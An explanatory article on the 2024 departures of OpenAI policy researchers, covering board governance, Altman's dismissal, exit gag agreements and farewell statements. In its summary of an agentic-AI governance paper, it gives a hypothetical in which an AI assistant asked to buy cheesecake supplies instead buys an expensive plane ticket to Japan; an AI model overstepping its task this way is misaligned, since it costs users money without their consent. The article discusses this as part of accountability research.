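# The 2024 departures of OpenAI policy researchers Gretchen Krueger, Rosie Campbell and their colleagues

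## OpenAI's policy researchers before the departures

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lost much of its policy research staff in 2024. These researchers studied how people might misuse the company's models, advised on when and how to release them, and wrote about the rules that should govern AI developers. Gretchen Krueger resigned in May and published a list of what she thought had to improve. Miles Brundage, who had led the group for years, left in October, and Rosie Campbell followed in November, after OpenAI had dissolved her team. On 7 May 2026, Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and was one of three witnesses that day who suggested that OpenAI was falling short of its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

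### The charity and the company

Musk helped Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launch OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and pledged $1 billion to it. In its answer to Musk's suit, OpenAI (2025) restated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all humanity. AGI means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. In 2018 the lab added a Charter, a statement of principles that puts humanity's benefit first.

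Training leading models is very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit limited partnership that could take investors' money. NBC San Diego describes the original nonprofit as its controlling shareholder. *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) reports that investors could claim a share of any eventual profit, up to a cap set when they invested, and that the commercial arm employed everyone who worked at OpenAI. Researchers like Krueger therefore worked for a business that answered to a nonprofit's board. If the business drifted from the Charter, the board could intervene, and could even fire the chief executive.

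### Two kinds of work on AI risk

Technical safety researchers try to change how a model behaves. The best-known such group at OpenAI was the Superalignment team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike led from 2023. At the time, developers steered their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, OpenAI conceded that such methods would fail for systems much smarter than people, because people could not reliably supervise them. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of nearly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. It gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023.

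Policy researchers mostly take the model as given and ask who should have access to it, what should be checked first, and who is responsible if it causes harm. GPT-2 is an early and unusually well-documented case. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the rest of this "staged release". OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

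The researchers used the gaps to look for misuse. They sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources, from curious amateurs to state-sponsored groups, and monitored the public forums where the lower two tiers tend to talk. They saw some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and no clear sharing of malicious code. Four outside institutions also worked with the model. Cornell University, for instance, studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. OpenAI negotiated terms with each partner separately, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard contract would suit them all.

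It is hard to tell from the quiet forums whether the delay worked or the danger was small all along. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could barely observe the most capable tier. OpenAI also could not enforce the delay alone, since students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to show that it was feasible.

The tactic set off a debate among outsiders, and some researchers still recommend it, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats the delay as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also argues that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, because an auditor chosen by the developer may worry about losing that access after publishing something unflattering. This is a typical policy research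 finding because it concerns who holds power over whom, a problem that further training of the model would not address.

The GPT-2 report lists fifteen authors in descending order of contribution, with Krueger eighth. Campbell is not an author, but a footnote probably refers to her. The Partnership on AI, through which companies and civil society groups work out shared practices, was running a project with OpenAI on when to publish risky research, and the footnote directs interested readers to a "Rosie" there, without giving a surname.

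The Policy Research team went on to do much more work of this sort. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, and with driving the first several system cards, which describe a new model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran. He also lists publications on regulating advanced AI and on computing hardware as a policy tool for governments. Brundage is describing his own teams, so his claims about their influence deserve some caution, though the authorship of the papers is easier to check.

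### What Krueger was asking for in 2020

Gretchen Krueger's profile page at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society, lists two other past employers, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and New York City's Economic Development Corporation. Her most prominent credit at OpenAI is on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a long report from April 2020. It has 59 authors, and Krueger is one of the five who contributed equally and served as corresponding authors. According to a note on the first page, the other 54 do not necessarily endorse everything in the report. They include Helen Toner, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, who joined OpenAI's board the following year.

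The report begins by criticising the ethics principles that more than 80 AI organisations, including OpenAI, had published by then. Such principles are not binding, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows them. Brundage and colleagues wrote that aeroplane passengers trust the laws, institutions and engineering norms around a manufacturer, rather than its publicity about safety. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that someone can support with evidence, and they made ten recommendations to help developers do so.

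One recommendation concerns audit trails. An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and ideally in its design and testing too. Suppose a company claims that it tested a medical AI system for a dangerous failure before releasing it. Together with independent auditing, which the same authors recommend, the mechanism would work roughly as follows:

1. A standards body, together with academics and industry, decides which records a developer must keep for systems of this kind. It has to weigh completeness against efficiency, and think about how to stop people from tampering with the log.
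2. The developer records each stage as it happens, from the definition of the system's purpose through changes to the code and training runs to the results of tests.
3. The developer links these records, so that one can follow each safety requirement to the piece of design that should meet it and on to the test that checked it.
4. Out of the linked records the developer builds an "assurance case", which consists of a claim, the argument for it and the evidence beneath the argument.
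5. An independent auditor, with secure access to confidential material, works back from the claim to the evidence. In the medical example, the auditor would look for a test of the version that the company actually released, with a date before the release. If the only test on file concerns an earlier version, the claim fails.

After an accident, investigators can use the same log much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that AI lacked the detailed standards for such records that nuclear power and other industries had, and that somebody would have to pay the auditors. Another difficulty is that the developer writes the log. An auditor can catch a broken link fairly easily, but the log won't show that a test is missing if nobody required it and nobody ran it.

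This is one reason the authors also cared about a company's own staff, who may know of unsafe practices that no outsider would find. They wrote that this knowledge helps only if employees know what their organisation is building and feel comfortable raising concerns, and if managers take those concerns seriously. They cited the then-recent revelations about engineering and management at Boeing as a warning. Krueger had been writing about accountability and documentation for at least four years when she put both on her list of things OpenAI had to improve.

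### Campbell and the question of who is to blame

By her own account, Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, which outside developers use to build products on the company's models. She then moved to the Policy Research team, where she worked closely with Brundage on governance and readiness for AGI. Her subjects included tests for dangerous capabilities, the possible sentience of digital systems, and the control of AI agents. She considered this research neglected and slightly weird, and was glad that the company supported it.

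The work on agents led to a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues in December 2023. Campbell is sixth of its sixteen authors, and Krueger is not listed. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* deals with AI systems that pursue complex goals with little direct supervision. This subject is closely related to the company's purpose, since the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

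The paper opens with an example in which a user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have done the shopping themselves, so each can blame the others. The paper argues that at least one person or legal entity must be accountable for every direct harm that nobody has compensated. It says society must first agree on baseline practices in order to identify who departed from them.

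They proposed seven such practices. One is to require human approval for high-stakes actions. Another, similar to the audit trail, is to make an agent's activity legible, for instance by giving the user a ledger of everything it has done. A third is to test whether an agent suits the task, which is hard because small errors compound. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

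Shavit and colleagues deliberately left out how to train a model that reliably follows its user's goals, which was the other researchers' job, because the techniques were changing too fast for anyone to name best practices. They also admitted that their seven practices would not be enough against catastrophic risks, and that competition would work against some of them. For example, using a second AI model to watch the first can double the running cost, so companies that compete on price have a reason to skimp on it. The paper ends most of its discussions of individual practices with a list of open questions, and according to its web page, OpenAI offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $100,000 to work on the subject.

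### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, a few weeks before that paper appeared, the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. It announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Meyer and Goldman write that the directors had lost trust in him after a number of incidents. Apparently he had not kept them informed about the release of ChatGPT.

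The decision lasted five days. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nearly all of the company's roughly 750 employees, including Campbell, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned, and Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

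In her resignation statement, posted under the handle hlntnr (2023), Toner wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and not about a desire to slow OpenAI's work. Many people saw the affair instead as a quarrel between those who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to press ahead. Toner gave no details, and she was defending her own vote.

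Testimony in Musk's suit has since made her account more plausible. In recorded evidence that the jury heard in May 2026, Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Murati now runs a rival AI company, which is a reason to discount her testimony somewhat, though she had quickly gone back to Altman's side in 2023. Former directors also criticised his honesty at the trial (Bloomberg Law, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, 2026).

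If Toner was right, the directors had faced a version of the problem she and Krueger had worked on in 2020. The board could fire the chief executive, but it depended on him for much of what it knew about the company and had no independent record to check what he told it. The letter also showed that the directors' legal control was of little use if the staff would not stay, a weakness the 2020 report had not covered. The nonprofit still controlled the commercial arm after the crisis. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

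## Krueger's resignation and public statement, May 2024

Krueger stayed at OpenAI for about six months after Altman's return. On Tuesday 14 May 2024 she gave notice, and a few hours later she heard that Leike and Sutskever, the chief scientist, were leaving too. The company had introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, the day before.

Sutskever left with a friendly message, saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike's announcement was "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). He explained why in posts on Friday 17 May, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. News also broke that day that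 OpenAI had dissolved the two men's Superalignment team. Krueger published her own thread on X the following Wednesday, 22 May.

Krueger wrote that she had made her decision independently, and the order of events supports this. Her wording may not have been independent, since she had five days to decide how to present her criticism in relation to Leike's. She said that she shared Leike's and Sutskever's concerns and had "additional and overlapping concerns" of her own. Sutskever had voiced none in public, so outsiders could compare hers only with Leike's.

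Several others had already left that spring. Daniel Kokotajlo quit by mid-April, after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. Sherry Lachman, OpenAI's head of social impact, and Chris Clark, who ran its nonprofit and strategic initiatives, also left.

### What Krueger wrote

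Krueger began the thread by writing that she admired and adored her teammates, and that Brundage, her manager, had given her "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime", according to CIO News' *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*. She also praised work that would continue without her. According to Goldman (2024), *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, her examples were democratic inputs (ways for the public to influence how AI behaves), wider access, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's scheme for assessing catastrophic risks) and confidence-building measures (an arms control term for steps that make rivals less suspicious of each other).

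Krueger made her criticism in one long sentence listing "foundational things" that "we" had to improve. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) quotes the whole list. She did not tie any item to an incident, date or document, so the meanings given below are only possible interpretations, based on her earlier work and public events.

- Decision-making processes: who decides that a model is ready for release, on what information, and who can object. The board's dismissal of Altman had raised the same question at the top of the company.
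- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision, and staff know whom to approach when the company breaks a promise.
- Transparency: OpenAI publishes what it tested and what it found, and tells its own employees enough to let them raise concerns.
- Documentation: the company keeps records like the audit trails of the 2020 report, so that someone can later check what it did.
- Policy enforcement: this could refer to the rules OpenAI sets for its customers, which do little if nobody looks for violations, or to the rules it sets for itself, which do little if a launch date can override them.
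- "The care with which we use our own technology": perhaps staff were using the models on confidential material, or to make decisions about users, with fewer checks than they would ask of a customer. This is the hardest item to interpret.
- Mitigations for effects on inequality, rights and the environment: examples would be tests for discrimination, protection of people's privacy, help for workers whom AI displaces, and limits on the electricity and water that data centres consume.

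It is unclear whom Krueger meant by "we". In *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning*, Harrison Dupré (2024) took the post as a warning about oversight in the AI industry. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats the items it lists as concerns about OpenAI. The phrase "our own technology" fits Gizmodo's reading better, at least for that item.

The list is therefore weak evidence that any particular thing went wrong. Most fast-growing companies could improve their documentation, and someone who has studied documentation for years will probably notice its absence more than most. But Krueger knew how OpenAI worked from the inside, and she thought the problems were serious enough to mention when she left a job she evidently valued.

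### Leike's complaint about resources

Leike was more specific. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute" (computing power), he wrote, and he said that crucial research was getting harder to do. His complaint about compute could be checked against a number, unlike Krueger's concerns, because in July 2023 OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Goldman mentions news that the company had failed to deliver it.

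The remedies differ too. OpenAI could have addressed much of Leike's complaint by giving his team more computing power, but that would not have settled who approves a release or who checks that the company follows its own policies. Most of the concerns Krueger listed are about questions like these.

Krueger's concerns still overlapped with Leike's. His best-known line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and the decision-making, documentation and enforcement that Krueger raised are all processes. He also listed "societal impact", along with security, monitoring and alignment, among the subjects that deserved more of OpenAI's attention. Krueger went further by naming inequality, rights and the environment.

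### The warning about division

In another post, Krueger wrote that tech companies can disempower those seeking to hold them accountable if they "sow division among those raising concerns or challenging their power", and that she cared deeply about preventing this. She also said that her concerns mattered to people and communities and were not "narrow, speculative, or disconnected".

Goldman thought the first remark suggested that OpenAI was setting its own ethics, safety and governance teams against one another. Gizmodo linked it to the rift that opened when Sutskever helped remove Altman. Both readings are possible, but Krueger wrote about "tech companies in general", and neither article gives an example of OpenAI doing what she described.

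An older disagreement among AI's critics probably explains more. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described it two days before her thread. Some people worry most that a future AI will escape human control. Others reply that such scenarios flatter AI researchers and that the real dangers are discrimination, scams and lost jobs. A company can exploit this disagreement by dismissing the first worry as speculative and the second as narrow, and it can avoid facing both groups at once by treating the two worries as disconnected. Krueger's three adjectives closely match these dismissals. She also listed concerns from both camps, endorsing Leike's and adding harms that people already face.

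Critics of AI companies could also become divided without a company causing it. A few weeks later, other former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the risks of AI and the agreements that kept staff quiet. In *The Open Letter*, a writer at CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, called the letter's focus on non-disclosure agreements "baffling" and asked why the signatories had not written about bias, inequality and misinformation. He also counted loss of control over AI among the real dangers, so his views were closer to the signatories' than his tone suggests. He missed that people under such agreements may be unable to describe the harms he wanted to hear about.

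### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Employees normally regard equity as theirs once it has vested, meaning that they have worked long enough to earn it. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people who left could lose even their vested equity unless they signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

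In the comments on *William_S's Shortform*, one reader noted that former employees repeatedly failed to answer when asked whether they had signed a gag order, and concluded that they had. Another reader, who had spoken to Kokotajlo a week after he left, reported that he had not signed. Kokotajlo expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth by refusing. Because he refused, he could say publicly what he had given up, and Piper could name him.

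Piper published many of the documents in Vox on 22 May, the day of Krueger's thread. Under the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The release OpenAI sent them included the lifetime restrictions, and in two cases OpenAI allowed only seven days to sign it, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one man refused and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not sell them in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash.

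OpenAI maintained that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, most departing employees gave in to the threat of losing it. Altman apologised on 18 May and wrote of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then found Altman's signature on the April 2023 incorporation papers and Kwon's on a letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. The signatures make Altman's ignorance harder to excuse, though they do not prove he lied, since executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI gave Vox no direct answer about how the clauses came to be included.

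On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that OpenAI also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Vox noted that the company had still not committed to letting everyone sell their units. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a later attempt to work out who was still bound, treats the small number of publicly confirmed releases as a reason for doubt.

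In August, two members of Congress wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI prevented workers from voicing concerns (Warren and Trahan, 2024). In January 2026, OpenAI published a revised policy on employees' right to raise concerns, including about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026).

### Did the release free Krueger to speak?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose summaries of these events circulated widely, wrote that Krueger could say some things thanks to OpenAI's new policies. The dates do not quite fit, because Krueger posted on Wednesday and the letter to former staff went out on Thursday. Business Insider's Indian site published its story about her at 7:10 on Thursday morning, Indian time, which was Wednesday evening in San Francisco.

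Krueger may have known that the release was coming. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that Wednesday. The same evening OpenAI sent Vox a statement that began "As we shared with employees today" and promised the release. It is unclear whether Krueger was still an employee then, and the press reports do not mention whether she signed anything. In any case, Altman's apology four days earlier had made it very awkward for OpenAI to punish a critic, and the public row probably protected her more than the letter did. She had given notice three days before Vox's first article, so she can't have counted on the row or the letter when she decided to leave.

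Harrison Dupré hinted that the old restrictions explained why the thread lacked detail. They may have, but even after a release from non-disparagement, an ordinary confidentiality agreement can still stop a former employee from disclosing the internal facts behind their criticism. Someone in that position would write much as Krueger did, criticizing the company without giving details.

### How others read the resignation

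Most of the press presented Krueger's resignation as a matter of safety. Business Insider put "safety concerns" in its headline, as did the short news item *Another OpenAI departure signals safety concerns*, which also stated that Sutskever had left over safety, although his farewell message gave no such reason. The label fits Krueger's endorsement of Leike's criticism but leaves out most of what she added.

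Mowshowitz noticed the addition and took her thread to show that OpenAI's failures of responsibility extended well beyond Superalignment. Yet such accounts easily leave out policy staff, as his own had the week before. He had adapted a list of safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, and removed O'Keefe because someone in policy and law was not clearly working on safety. That is a defensible way to count technical researchers, but it would have excluded Krueger too, and a reader who judged the damage from the list would have seen seven names and no policy research.

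Some interpretations were less alarming. Axios thought the exits were at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" over a strategy of speed as a sign of a larger divide. Daniel Newman, an analyst, told Goldman that some of OpenAI's troubles were common in any company growing so fast. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June that most employees seemed content and that people still competed for jobs there. These accounts are compatible with Krueger's list, because staff can be content at a company that documents its decisions badly, and rapid growth often leads to bad documentation.

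### OpenAI's reply and the new committee

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's questions about Krueger. Altman and Brockman had answered Leike on 18 May in a joint note, which Brockman posted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before this was popular, and done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely. They expected the future to be harder, and accepted that their safety standards might delay releases. Altman had already conceded that Leike was right and "we have a lot more to do". They did not mention computing power, the subject of Leike's most easily checked complaint.

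Ten days later OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee, which would spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and his fellow directors D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman were members. The other five members were employees who led OpenAI's work on preparedness, safety systems, alignment, security and research. Six of the nine members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI. Altman would help write the recommendations, receive them as a director and carry them out as chief executive. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) expected Altman's role to draw scrutiny after Leike's criticism.

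In September OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, from the committee, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Together with the full board, they could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

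This was a real change to two things on Krueger's list, decision-making and accountability, and OpenAI also promised to explain more of its safety work. The five areas in the committee's recommendations did not include inequality, rights or the environment. Committee members would rely on company leaders to brief them on each major release, much as the old board had relied on Altman, but they would also hear regularly from the safety and security teams.

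## Brundage's exit, the end of AGI Readiness and Campbell's farewell, June to December 2024

While OpenAI was setting up its new safety committee, more of the people who had worked on the risks of AGI left. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

AGI safety here means finding ways to stop a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, so Kokotajlo's count excludes staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. The departed staff Goldman names include Leike and the co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman. Goldman does not name Krueger or O'Keefe, so it is unclear how many policy researchers Kokotajlo counted, although he had been a governance researcher himself.

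The figure of 14 out of 30 is Kokotajlo's estimate. He had left in April, so he knew of the later exits only from outside, and by August he was a prominent critic of the company. He could not say why each person had gone, but thought they were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI did not answer Goldman at first. A day later a spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", but neither confirmed nor disputed the number. Fourteen out of 30 is slightly less than half, but in October *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, put the loss at more than half.

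Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. Two months later, Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving.

### What AGI Readiness worked on

By then Brundage's group had become the AGI Readiness team. Steven Adler, one of its members, described the change in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the researchers had helped to interest policymakers in regulating the most advanced models, testing them for dangerous capabilities and governing computing power. They felt they had largely succeeded, so they looked further ahead and chose to work on what it would take to be ready if OpenAI, or anyone else, built AGI.

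Adler's main project was on "personhood credentials", which would let someone prove that they are a person without revealing which one. AI agents can do more and more of what a person does on a computer, and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out no longer work well. In Adler's example, a US passport holder uses the signed data on the passport's chip to prove to an issuer that the passport is valid, without revealing anything else. The issuer then gives them a credential that shows only that they have a US passport. An AI agent could later present a signed delegation from the holder to show a website that it acts for a real person.

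The design involves trade-offs. If the issuer keeps a record linking names to credentials, it can replace a lost credential, but the holder has less privacy. With several issuers, nobody has to trust a single government or company, but one person might collect several credentials and use them to run fake accounts. This is policy research of the kind Campbell called "slightly weird", and it is not obvious which product team would take it on.

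The team also tried to define levels of AGI, because people who argue about when it will arrive often have different systems in mind. Brundage, now Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advised executives and the board. Adler said that even on this team he sometimes found it hard to tell which models were coming and what they could do, because OpenAI had tightened its rules on who could know what. That must have made it harder for the team to judge whether the company was ready.

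### Brundage explains himself

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave that Friday, after more than six years. He gave several reasons in his post and said he could not rank them.

Brundage's first reason for leaving was that he had no time for some research he thought important and found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, took this to mean that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on him. Brundage was less definite, writing that OpenAI had become very high-profile, with many people reviewing its output from different angles. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's, but "for me the constraints have become too much".

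He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. He wrote that people are right to be suspicious of policy ideas from a company with money at stake, and that they often dismiss industry warnings about rapid progress as hype. Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and he expected to be more useful preparing the rest of the world from outside.

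Brundage's statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either, attracted the most attention. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wrote that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, which depended on safety culture, regulation and how difficult the safety problems turned out to be. He called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career.

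A company can be unready for something that doesn't exist yet and still be preparing well, so the statement is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it sounds. It does show that the company's own adviser on AGI readiness would not say it was on track.

The post was friendly to OpenAI overall. Brundage thought most people who got the chance to work there should take it. He thanked Altman and Kwon, among many others, for their input on earlier drafts, which may partly explain the tone. His message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduced, was a little sharper. He wrote that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink", and that staff were obliged to speak up, especially when it was hard. He believed people usually overestimate the downsides of speaking up.

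Adler recalled that when OpenAI was smaller, staff could raise concerns with one another anonymously and see what their colleagues thought. By his account, that was no longer really possible, and he felt it had become harder to be candid.

### Where the team went

OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness as Brundage left. The group's Economic Research team, which Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. OpenAI spread the remaining staff among other teams. Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam that was meant to promote OpenAI's mission inside the company.

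OpenAI offered Brundage funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones for whatever he did next. It assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or look as though it did.

OpenAI decided not to give the team a new leader. It is unclear whether Brundage's resignation led OpenAI to break up the team or he already knew a break-up was coming. Meyer suspected that losing the economists might have been a final straw.

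### Ngo and Adler follow

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2021 and reported to Brundage, resigned on 13 November. He told colleagues that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, according to Data Center Dynamics. But he had many unanswered questions about "the events of the last twelve months", which made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He said the "making AGI" part of the company's mission seemed to be going well, but he had found it much harder than he expected to contribute to making it "go well", especially where the survival of humanity was concerned.

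Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* adds that Ngo had "really enjoyed" his time there and planned to do mostly independent research. In a later online comment, someone who appears to be Ngo wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders was a significant factor in his leaving, but that bad safety policies were not, because it is very hard to know which policies a company should adopt now.

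Adler also left in mid-November, after four years, but did not announce it until 27 January 2025. He had run product safety, worked on the release of GPT-4, and co-led the work on dangerous capability tests with Campbell. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts in which he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and wrote that no lab had solved the problem of keeping AI aligned with human goals. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up.

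Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* presents this fear as his reason for resigning, but in the quoted posts he was writing about the whole industry and did not say that this was why he left. He was also a member of a team that OpenAI had just dissolved.

### Campbell's note

Campbell told her colleagues on Slack in November that she was leaving, and published the message on her Substack a few days later. She had previously led a team called Policy Frontiers, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

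Campbell wrote that the mission of safe and beneficial AGI had always driven her, and that "after Miles's departure and the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team" she believed she could pursue it better outside OpenAI. She thanked the company for supporting her research, unusual work that it had funded for years, but wrote with some sadness that she could no longer see a role there in which to continue it.

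She had also been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year" and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. She did not name the shifts. Her "last ~year" and Ngo's "last twelve months" both go back to November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned. She and Ngo may have had the same events in mind, though the period also covers the row over exit agreements, the end of Superalignment and plans to restructure the company.

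Campbell closed with four pieces of advice, "at the risk of being presumptuous":

- The mission "is not simply to 'build AGI'", and much remained to be done to make sure it benefits humanity. This is Ngo's distinction again.
- Staff should take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's current approach to safety would not be enough for the far more powerful systems it expected this decade. She did not claim that the approach was failing on existing models.
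- They should try to say true things even when these are inconvenient. Brundage had asked for much the same a month earlier.
- They should act "with appropriate gravitas", since they were not building just another tech product.

The last of these recalls Leike, who had told OpenAI's employees in May to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Fortune, 2024). Campbell may have been quoting him on purpose, or she may just have remembered the phrase. The similarities with Brundage and Ngo are less surprising because the three had worked closely together, so their notes are better read as one group's shared view of the company than as three independent observations.

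In her thread, Krueger had listed institutional practices that an auditor could inspect, such as documentation and policy enforcement. Campbell wrote instead about the mission, the culture and a job that no longer existed, and most of her advice concerned attitudes, which are much harder to check. She also looked ahead to stronger systems, whereas Krueger had named harms to people now. The messages differed partly because Campbell was saying goodbye to colleagues who would stay and whom she hoped to encourage.

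### Losing critics or outgrowing them

Much of the press read these exits as a protest. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* counted Campbell's exit among departures over OpenAI's "safety practices", and PC Gamer pictured the safety team rowing away in its own dinghy. On this view, the company was shedding its internal critics. Kokotajlo had similarly described people who focused on AGI safety as "increasingly marginalized" in August.

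In their farewell notes, Campbell wrote that she could see no place for her work, Brundage that he found the limits on publishing too much, and Ngo that he had trouble trusting that his work would do good. Obsolete quoted a commenter on Brundage's remark that he had already told executives what they needed to do. The commenter reasoned that if Brundage had nothing left to tell them, it was because they weren't listening.

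That is possible, but Brundage didn't write it, and someone who has given the same advice for years may just want a new audience. Obsolete had a subtler theory, that a worried researcher might choose to leave politely because open criticism puts pressure on a company but also discourages careful people from joining. But a contented Brundage would have written a mild post too, so we can't tell from the post whether he was unhappy.

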